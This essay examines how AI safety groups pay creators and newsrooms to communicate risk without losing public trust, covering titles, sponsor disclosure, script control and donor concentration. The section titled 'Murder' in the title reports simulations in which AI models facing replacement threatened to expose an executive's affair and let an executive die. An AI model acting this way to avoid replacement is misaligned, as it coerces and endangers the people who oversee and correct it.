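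The result is consistent with the message tests because Kestin and Soares measured what people believed after an hour of argument, while Seismic and Social Change Lab measured which subject would make people act after a short text. A newcomer at Harvard could have raised her estimate by 20 points and still preferred to sign a petition about children's chatbots. Kestin and Soares did not ask whether anyone trusted Soares more or less afterwards. A ten-minute sponsored video also has nobody on stage asking difficult questions, which was the feature most likely to have reassured a doubtful audience.

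### "Murder" in the title

A warning can sound extreme because the danger is extreme or because somebody has exaggerated it. The two are hard to tell apart on YouTube. For example, Drew Spartz says his video about an Anthropic experiment took off only after he changed "blackmail" to "murder" in the title.

The new word, "murder", was not necessarily false. In simulations that Anthropic published in 2025, AI models that faced replacement threatened to reveal an executive's affair. In a more contrived scenario, many of them cancelled an emergency alert and left an executive to die in an overheated server room. If Spartz's video covered both scenarios, either word described something in it. But both scenarios were fictional, and someone who sees "murder" on a thumbnail will probably imagine a real victim.

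Nobody has to lie for titles to drift this way. A creator who tries several and keeps whichever gets the most clicks will end up with stronger words over the years. Funders who pay for attention encourage it. On the scoring formula that Chen and Abramovitch use to compare channels, a title that multiplied the views by ten would still multiply the score by five if a strict rater halved the video's fidelity weight as a punishment. (Spartz can't be sure that the title made the difference, since videos sometimes take off for no visible reason.)

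The viewers who feel cheated are unlikely to distinguish between a frightening subject and a misleading title. They may conclude that people who warn about AI exaggerate, and a sponsor who reads their comments may conclude that the public can't bear to hear about the danger, when the viewers were actually reacting to the inaccurate title.

### Warnings that have become familiar

How extreme a claim sounds depends partly on who else is making it. By September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Axios was reporting that the extinction debate had reached lawmakers, investors and millions of ordinary people. Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within ten years at more than 10%. Geoffrey Hinton has said 10% to 20%, and Elon Musk has given estimates as high as 20%. Paul Christiano, who had just joined OpenAI's board, expected people to lose control of superintelligence permanently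 if companies built it without better safety methods. Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed banning superintelligence.

A presenter who repeats these figures accurately will frighten some viewers. Axios notes that inside a laboratory, 10% can express great uncertainty about a new technology, while other people hear it as they would an airline safety chief's odds of a crash. Explaining the uncertainty would help, but lowering the number to sound more reasonable would misreport what the researchers believe.

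Seismic and Social Change Lab both finished their tests before Coxon resigned. Their participants may have associated extinction by AI with films, and people who have since heard the claim from AI companies' own staff could react differently. Audiences could also react differently now to choices that creators made earlier. When SciShow left the word "extinction" out of its October 2025 episode, it may have spared some viewers a claim they would have found ridiculous. A year later, many of those viewers would have noticed the omission.

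## How AI safety organisations can pay for communication and keep it credible

An AI safety organisation can't make human extinction sound like a moderate claim without misreporting what it believes, but it can decide whose names viewers hear, who approves the final script, and whose money it accepts. Most of these choices reduce reach or persuasiveness somewhat, and the evidence that they protect trust ranges from fairly good to almost none.

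### What the written policies require

The most detailed policy belongs to a news publication. Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* names Coefficient Giving, Dustin Moskovitz's foundation, as the main funder. Funders take no part in choosing or reviewing stories, and reporters must mention the relationship when they write about a funder. Staff can't own shares in individual companies they cover, or accept gifts worth more than about $50. Transformer also states its view that transformative AI may arrive in the coming decades and could pose large risks, so readers can take that into account. However, reporters do not have to disclose friendships, even though many people in AI safety know each other.

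Filter, a magazine about drug policy, goes further in disclosing its funding. Under its *Editorial Independence Policy*, it labels every article funded by a grant for a particular topic. It also names everyone who gives $500 or more in a year, except private individuals who insist on anonymity, so a rich donor could easily stay unnamed.

Creators have fewer rules. UTS (2026) reports that Hank Green published "The Hank Green AI Policy" after fans caught him using AI for his scripts. Adam Ragusea, another popular YouTuber, responded by asking what professional standards apply to the work he and Green do. A similar page about sponsors could help viewers.

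*The first AI Safety Creator Affiliate Program*, a plan to pay more than 100 small creators, has the loosest terms. Akshyae Singh, who leads the Frame Fellowship, asked donors for up to $55,000 to fund it in late 2025. Singh proposed to turn safety research into briefs with talking points, let creators present them in their own way, and review each video before publication. Ten creators had already posted at least 15 videos. The proposal lists ControlAI as a partner but contains no rule about telling viewers who paid.

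| Programme or creator | Telling the audience | Control over content |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute accelerator | Creators must disclose the support | Priority topics, no published rule on scripts |
| ControlAI sponsorships | Apparently no published rule | Apparently no published rule |
| Frame Fellowship | Apparently no published rule | 60% of output on AI's effects |
| Singh's affiliate programme | No rule in the proposal | Talking points and review before publication |
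| Tarbell Center grants | A credit line under each article | Staff and donors stay out of the story |
| Transformer | Names its main funder, and any funder it covers | Funders stay out of the story |
| Filter | Labels articles that topic grants paid for | Editors decide what the coverage says |
| Kurzgesagt | Credits sponsors and lists partners | No influence for sponsors, by its own account |

The institute's rule binds the creator, while the journalists' rules mainly bind the funder. A sponsored video needs both kinds of rule. None of the creator programmes appears to promise in writing that creators can disagree with the sponsor and keep the money.

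### Naming the sponsor and its donors

YouTube's standard label shows only that somebody paid, so the creator has to name the sponsor. The best place to do this is in the video itself, aloud and on screen, before the sponsor's main claims. The advertising experiments are fairly good evidence that people overlook brief labels and forget early ones, and that disclosure slightly reduces credibility on average.

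Leaving off the sponsorship label is also becoming riskier. In September 2026 YouTube announced software that will detect undeclared sponsorship in new videos and label it, according to PPC Land's *YouTube will label brand deals that creators fail to disclose*. YouTube hasn't explained how the software will work, and it may have trouble detecting a nonprofit's grant when the video shows no product or discount code.

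Naming the sponsor's own donors helps viewers who have never heard of the sponsor. The evidence comes from election advertisements, where naming donors made an unknown group's attack slightly less persuasive. A full list of donors can be too long to read out, so a workable rule would be to name any donor who supplies more than a quarter of the sponsor's income or who could gain from what the video says, and link to a list of the rest.

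In late 2025, a Tarbell fellow at NBC News reported that OpenAI had made legal threats against nonprofits that criticised it. One of the nonprofits in the story was the Future of Life Institute, which helps to fund Tarbell. *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025) reports that NBC added a note about the connection only after OpenAI complained. Even if the story was accurate, OpenAI could now talk about the funding instead. Tarbell could prevent a repeat by requiring the newsrooms that host its fellows to adopt the rule Transformer already follows.

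Honest labelling can shrink a video's audience far more in Europe. Since October 2025 YouTube has required creators to declare sponsored videos that count as political under EU law, a category that includes attempts to influence legislation. PPC Land reports that YouTube then blocks these videos throughout the EU. A sponsored episode that asks Europeans to write to their lawmakers would probably qualify. If 15% of a channel's viewers live in the EU, declaring the video would lose all of them, three times the 5% loss in the earlier hypothetical example of a sponsorship label. The sponsor can avoid this by paying for an explanation of the danger without an appeal for a law, but it would then lose the letters that the appeal might have prompted.

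### Leaving the script to the creator

Sponsors can give creators a lot of freedom and still keep a veto. 80,000 Hours, a career advice nonprofit, paid for a one-minute advertisement in a video by the British YouTuber Tom Scott. The staff member who negotiated the deal wrote in the comments on *Nice 1min 80,000 Hours ad on YouTube video* that creators should use their own tone and judgement, which in the staff member's experience also gets more people to respond. But the same person signed off on the script and the finished film. Such approval is normal for an advertisement, but in an episode entirely about the sponsor's cause, it would give the sponsor control over what looks like the channel's own research.

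A better contract would pay the creator a fixed fee, let the sponsor comment on a draft, and let the creator ignore the comments. This follows from Don Moore's advice to remove conflicts of interest instead of only disclosing them. Apparently nobody has tested whether viewers trust a video more when they know the creator had this freedom, so the case for it rests on reasoning. The drawback is that a creator who controls the script may leave out the sponsor's most important point, as SciShow did with the word "extinction".

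Viewers can't know about this freedom unless somebody publishes the terms. The useful terms to publish are the fee, the brief, who saw the draft, whether payment depends on views, and whether the creator may criticise the sponsor. Open Philanthropy's page on a Kurzgesagt contract gave the sum, the length and the purpose, and Kurzgesagt's staff reviewed the page before publication. Creators may not want other sponsors to see their rates, but viewers would learn nearly as much from a price range.

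Paying by views can reward creators for frightening titles. Singh's plan would pay $100 for a video with 5,000 to 50,000 views, $200 for up to 100,000, and $400 above that. If a sober title would bring 40,000 views and a frightening one 110,000, the frightening title would multiply the audience by 2.75 and the fee by four. Singh's review before publication might catch a false statement, but a title can frighten people without being false. A flat fee removes the extra reward, although the creator still earns more from YouTube's advertising when more people watch.

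### Funding work that could come out either way

Medical research offers the best evidence that rules can limit selective reporting. Researchers could once measure many outcomes and emphasise whichever looked best. Since 2000 they have increasingly had to register in advance what they will measure. In a 2015 study, Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined 55 large heart disease trials funded by the US government. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit, compared with 2 of the 25 published later. Better standard treatment may explain part of the fall, since it leaves less room for a new drug to help, but registration probably also prevented some flattering results.

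A sponsor can copy this for a video by publishing the question before the creator starts work and paying in full whatever the answer. "How likely is it that people will lose control of AI?" leaves the conclusion open, while "Why we could lose control of AI" presupposes one. The sponsor can't be sure what the video will conclude, and the method works only if the sponsor also publishes the episodes that disappoint it. A funder who commissions ten episodes and promotes only the three most worrying is again choosing the conclusion.

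Foundations have long paid for journalism without dictating its conclusions. They have given nonprofit newsrooms $11 billion since 2009, according to figures cited by CJR, which also describes the tension between keeping donors happy and staying independent. *Tarbell Center offering grants for AI reporting* (Roush, 2026) describes Tarbell's June 2026 call for proposals. The six subjects it lists, including AI policy, jobs and developments in China, allow a reporter to reach almost any conclusion.

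The donors' hopes are less open-ended. The Future of Life Institute's *Tarbell* (2025) describes a $150,000 grant for reporting on "current & future harms from AI". On its fundraising page, the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism lists journalists' scepticism about transformative AI and its risks among the reasons for poor coverage. An organisation that regards scepticism as a problem to solve will find it hard to judge sceptical pitches fairly, even if Tarbell is right that many sceptical reporters haven't studied the evidence. Putting a known sceptic on the judging panel could help.

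There is modest evidence that Tarbell's independence rules work. Tani found that fellows had produced newsworthy scoops, some positive about AI or critical of both OpenAI and Anthropic. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher whom several fellows had interviewed, wrote on the fundraising page that they asked more critical questions and made fewer errors than the average journalist. He was not neutral, because he was recommending a $10,000 donation. Tani still thinks editors should hesitate before accepting reporters paid by an outside group with a point of view, because so few people already trust the media.

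### Including the best opposing case

A sponsor that wants viewers to believe the creator spoke freely can ask the creator to include the strongest objection to the sponsor's message. Viewers may see this as honest, and they will be less surprised when they hear the objection elsewhere. Daniel O'Keefe's 1999 review of persuasion experiments found that messages that raise an objection and answer it are more persuasive than messages that ignore it. Outside advertising, messages that raised an objection without answering it were slightly less persuasive than those that ignored it.

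This research gives sponsors an incentive to include only the objections they can refute. They can't refute the point that experts disagree about how soon superintelligence might arrive, or whether it will. A creator who mentions this disagreement may persuade fewer people, but a video that hides it would give viewers a false picture of what experts know.

Who makes the opposing case also matters. A presenter who scripts an objection can easily weaken it. At Harvard, Greg Kestin questioned Nate Soares at length, and the audience still left more worried on average. Without a comparison group, this can't show that the questioning helped, but serious opposition evidently doesn't have to stop the message from persuading people. A sponsored episode could give two or three minutes to a researcher who thinks the danger is remote, and let that researcher check the edit.

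### Whose money to accept

An organisation with several donors can afford to annoy one of them. Counting names overstates this protection. Suppose one donor provides 60% of the income and ten others provide 4% each. Economists measure concentration by squaring the shares and adding them up, and dividing one by the result gives the number of equal donors that would be just as concentrated:

1 ÷ (0.6² + 10 × 0.04²) = 1 ÷ 0.376 ≈ 2.7

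If five of the ten small donors get their money from the large one, the large donor's real share is 80% and the figure falls to about 1.5. Tarbell's supporters, who include Coefficient Giving, the Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, illustrate the difficulty. The last two are connected through Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded the institute and supplies most of the fund's money.

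Spreading funding across more donors probably does more for independence than for public trust, since having many small donors didn't help the groups in the election experiments. It also takes time. Marcus Abramovitch, who compared the cost-effectiveness of AI safety channels, gave money to Tarbell but complained on its page about "trying very hard for non-OP dollars", meaning money from anyone except Open Philanthropy, and called this a sort of tragedy of the commons. His complaint is fair if every group spends months pursuing the same few alternative donors, but much less so if the new donors come from outside the movement.

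Declining money from people with stakes in AI companies would remove the cause of the suspicion. The experiments with Kellogg's suggest that respectable partners don't fully make up for a funder with a financial interest. But refusing this money is also the most expensive option, because early Anthropic investors such as Moskovitz and Tallinn fund much of the field.

In September 2026 Tarbell returned $28,650 in donations it had raised through Manifund, because Manifund had hired Caroline Ellison, who pleaded guilty to fraud over the collapse of FTX. The sum was less than 0.5% of the $6.4 million that Tarbell had set out to raise. Refusing money from Coefficient Giving, the main funder of Tarbell's publication Transformer, would be harder. Transformer's reporters can't own shares in AI companies, but Coefficient Giving draws on the fortune of an early Anthropic investor.

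Few organisations could survive refusing all money from donors with a stake in AI companies, so refusals should start where the conflict of interest is worst. Groups that rank AI companies by safety, or report on Anthropic, have the strongest reason to find other funding. An organisation campaigning to ban superintelligence can more reasonably accept the money and disclose the donor's stake, because its campaign would hurt that investment.

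### Checking facts and answering questions

Kurzgesagt promises to have experts check every video and to provide a list of sources with each one. Sponsors could pay for this on any channel. The creator should choose the checkers, and at least one should doubt the sponsor's case, because a sympathetic expert may miss exaggerations. The Rational Animations script still contained an exaggeration after several rounds of feedback from ControlAI. CeSIA spent 20 hours helping a French YouTuber. A check that took as long would cost $1,200 at an assumed $60 an hour, or 6% of a $20,000 fee.

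Fact-checkers need funding too. The Poynter Institute, which hosts the International Fact-Checking Network, publishes its main funding sources and says it keeps complete control of its editorial content, so it asks for the same kind of trust as the people it checks. Viewers who are willing to take the time can check the sources listed under a video themselves, without having to trust whoever funds the video or the fact-checkers.

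Some mistakes will get through anyway. Transformer marks each correction in the article and, for serious errors in a newsletter, repeats it in the next edition. A creator can do much the same with a pinned comment and a sentence in the next episode. When viewers criticised Kurzgesagt's 2024 video on exercise as too simple, the channel consulted more experts and released a new version within about two months. Remaking a video is expensive. There is also little evidence on whether public corrections raise trust in a channel or just draw attention to its errors. A better reason to correct errors is that the sponsor would otherwise keep paying to spread something false.

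Organisations should also write their answer to questions about funding before anyone asks. Kevin Folta and the Sierra Club both suffered for making statements about their funding that were true only when read narrowly. Organisations should therefore cover past as well as present funding, give the sums, and state what the funder could and couldn't change. Readers should still find the answer accurate if all the emails behind it become public.

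An organisation may have to explain even a grant it never paid. In January 2023 the Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on a controversial rejected grant proposal*, about an application from the foundation behind Nya Dagbladet, a Swedish newspaper that critics describe as far-right. The institute had rejected the proposal but still had to answer questions about how it had handled the application. A dated record of each decision and the reasons for it would make such answers quicker to give and easier to check. Like most advice on handling a scandal, this is based on a few cases, not on experiments.

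### If the other side hides its money

The most serious objection to all this is that it puts honest organisations at a disadvantage. Build American AI paid for videos that didn't clearly name it. Pulitzer Center's *The Complicated Relationship Between Journalism Funding and Tech* (2026) cites reporting that the Washington Post published editorials favouring data centres, often without clearly disclosing that its owner, Jeff Bezos, is the largest shareholder of Amazon, which operates many of them. If AI safety organisations label all the content they pay for while their opponents don't label theirs, audiences will discount only the warnings about AI.

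As a hypothetical example, suppose each side reaches a million undecided people, and an unlabelled video persuades 10% of them while a labelled one persuades 9%. The side that hides its funding wins over 100,000 people, and the side that discloses it wins over 90,000. To catch up, the honest side has to reach about 111,000 more people, which raises its costs by roughly 11%. That is a real disadvantage, but a well-funded campaign can afford it. Being outspent three to one by opponents is a much bigger disadvantage than labelling.

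AI safety organisations also have more to lose from hiding payments, because critics already suspect them of it. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* notes that the investor Marc Andreessen has dismissed warnings about AI risk as propaganda paid for by "unaccountable dark money". An organisation that publishes everything can answer him by pointing to its records. One that hides payments because its opponents do would prove him right, and could no longer credibly object when they hide theirs.

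Disclosure won't satisfy everyone. In the Rainey Center survey that Linzer and colleagues cite, 18% of respondents thought campaigns should be free to pay creators to promote candidates if the payment is disclosed, and another 17% would allow it for some kinds of content. The lasting remedy for the disadvantage is a law that binds both sides. AI safety organisations could campaign for one that covers nonprofits paying for videos about policy, which the bill now before Congress would not cover.

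### Urgency and speaking in one's own name

Some people who fear superintelligence think there is no time for this approach. If superintelligence could arrive within a few years, a sponsor might reasonably prefer a hundred accurate scripts next month to ten thoughtful episodes next year. Scripts also prevent mistakes, which matters when creators are new to a technical subject.

Urgency is a better reason to brief creators quickly than to give them an undisclosed script. A sponsor can send facts, sources and an expert's phone number within a day, and the creator's own wording may work better than a script if the experience at 80,000 Hours is typical. Short timelines also leave less time to recover from a scandal. Laws and treaties usually take longer than a month, so the public would have to stay persuaded after the videos had aired. If a sponsor needs exact wording, the creator can read it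 as the sponsor's statement so that viewers don't mistake it for the creator's opinion.

Organisations could instead stop paying others and speak for themselves, so that viewers would know exactly who was trying to persuade them. But hardly anyone would watch, judging by the roughly 8,000 views on ControlAI's own channel. Organisations can buy an audience through advertising in the United States, but much less easily in Europe. Google's *Update to Political Content policy (September 2025)* (2025) bars political advertising in the EU, and Meta's *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025) leaves campaigners there with only unpaid posts. TikTok bans political advertising, and a November 2023 version of its rules counts advocacy for or against "regulatory outcomes" as such.

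An official spokesperson also brings risks. The Center for AI Safety hired John Sherman, a former television producer, as its director of public engagement and parted with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he talked about burning down AI laboratories. He said he regretted the wording. The centre could at least act quickly, because his role was public. Sherman later told Transformer that the movement needs "regular people" who talk to their own communities.

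An interview lets the organisation's own expert make the case on a popular channel, under the organisation's name, without paying the host. Green's unsponsored conversation with Soares is one example. However, an organisation can't commission large numbers of interviews, and a host who invites only one side can still give viewers a poor picture of the debate.

### A disclosure for an invented video

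Suppose a science channel makes a 15-minute episode about AI escaping human control. The sponsor is the Breakwater Project, an invented nonprofit, and its largest donor is an equally invented investor, Ruth Amsel. YouTube's label appears at the start. About four minutes in, before the episode turns to the evidence that Breakwater cares about most, the presenter says:

> "The Breakwater Project paid us $40,000 to make this episode. It campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, and more than half its money comes from Ruth Amsel, who owns shares in Anthropic. Breakwater chose the subject and commented on our draft. We decided what to change, and it had to pay us no matter what we concluded. I think Breakwater is right about the safety tests and too confident about the dates. The contract and our sources are in the description."

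"Paid us $40,000" is plainer than "partnered with us", and stating the amount now means a later headline can't reveal it. Viewers can tell from "to make this episode" that the money paid for the whole programme, not just a one-minute advertisement in it. The next sentence gives the motive, which people can't guess from a name like Breakwater. It names Amsel because she provides most of the money, and mentions her shares because viewers who learned of them later might feel tricked.

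The presenter says that Breakwater "chose the subject and commented on our draft" because her claim of independence would sound too good to be true if she left out the influence Breakwater did have. That claim is worth making only if the contract supports it, so she links to the contract. If Breakwater could have withheld the fee, she should say "Breakwater approved the script" and accept the loss of credibility.

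The presenter's own opinion is the most informative part, because money doesn't easily explain why a paid speaker would disagree with her sponsor. She must not invent a disagreement to seem independent. If she agrees with Breakwater about everything, she can say so, and say whether she already agreed before Breakwater contacted her. She doesn't tell viewers to make up their own minds, because the coin-jar experiments suggest that this warning could make her feel free to exaggerate.

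The statement takes about half a minute, or 3% of the episode, and nobody has tested this wording. The sentence about Amsel will probably make the episode somewhat less persuasive. A sponsor could measure the effect before release by showing half of a test audience a version without the sentence.

In a one-minute video, the presenter could say, "Breakwater, which wants to ban superintelligence, paid for this, and I wrote it." That leaves out Amsel, whose name would have to appear in text on the screen. TikTok bans paid political content even when the disclosure is clear, so any video that Breakwater pays for there should explain the danger without asking for a law.
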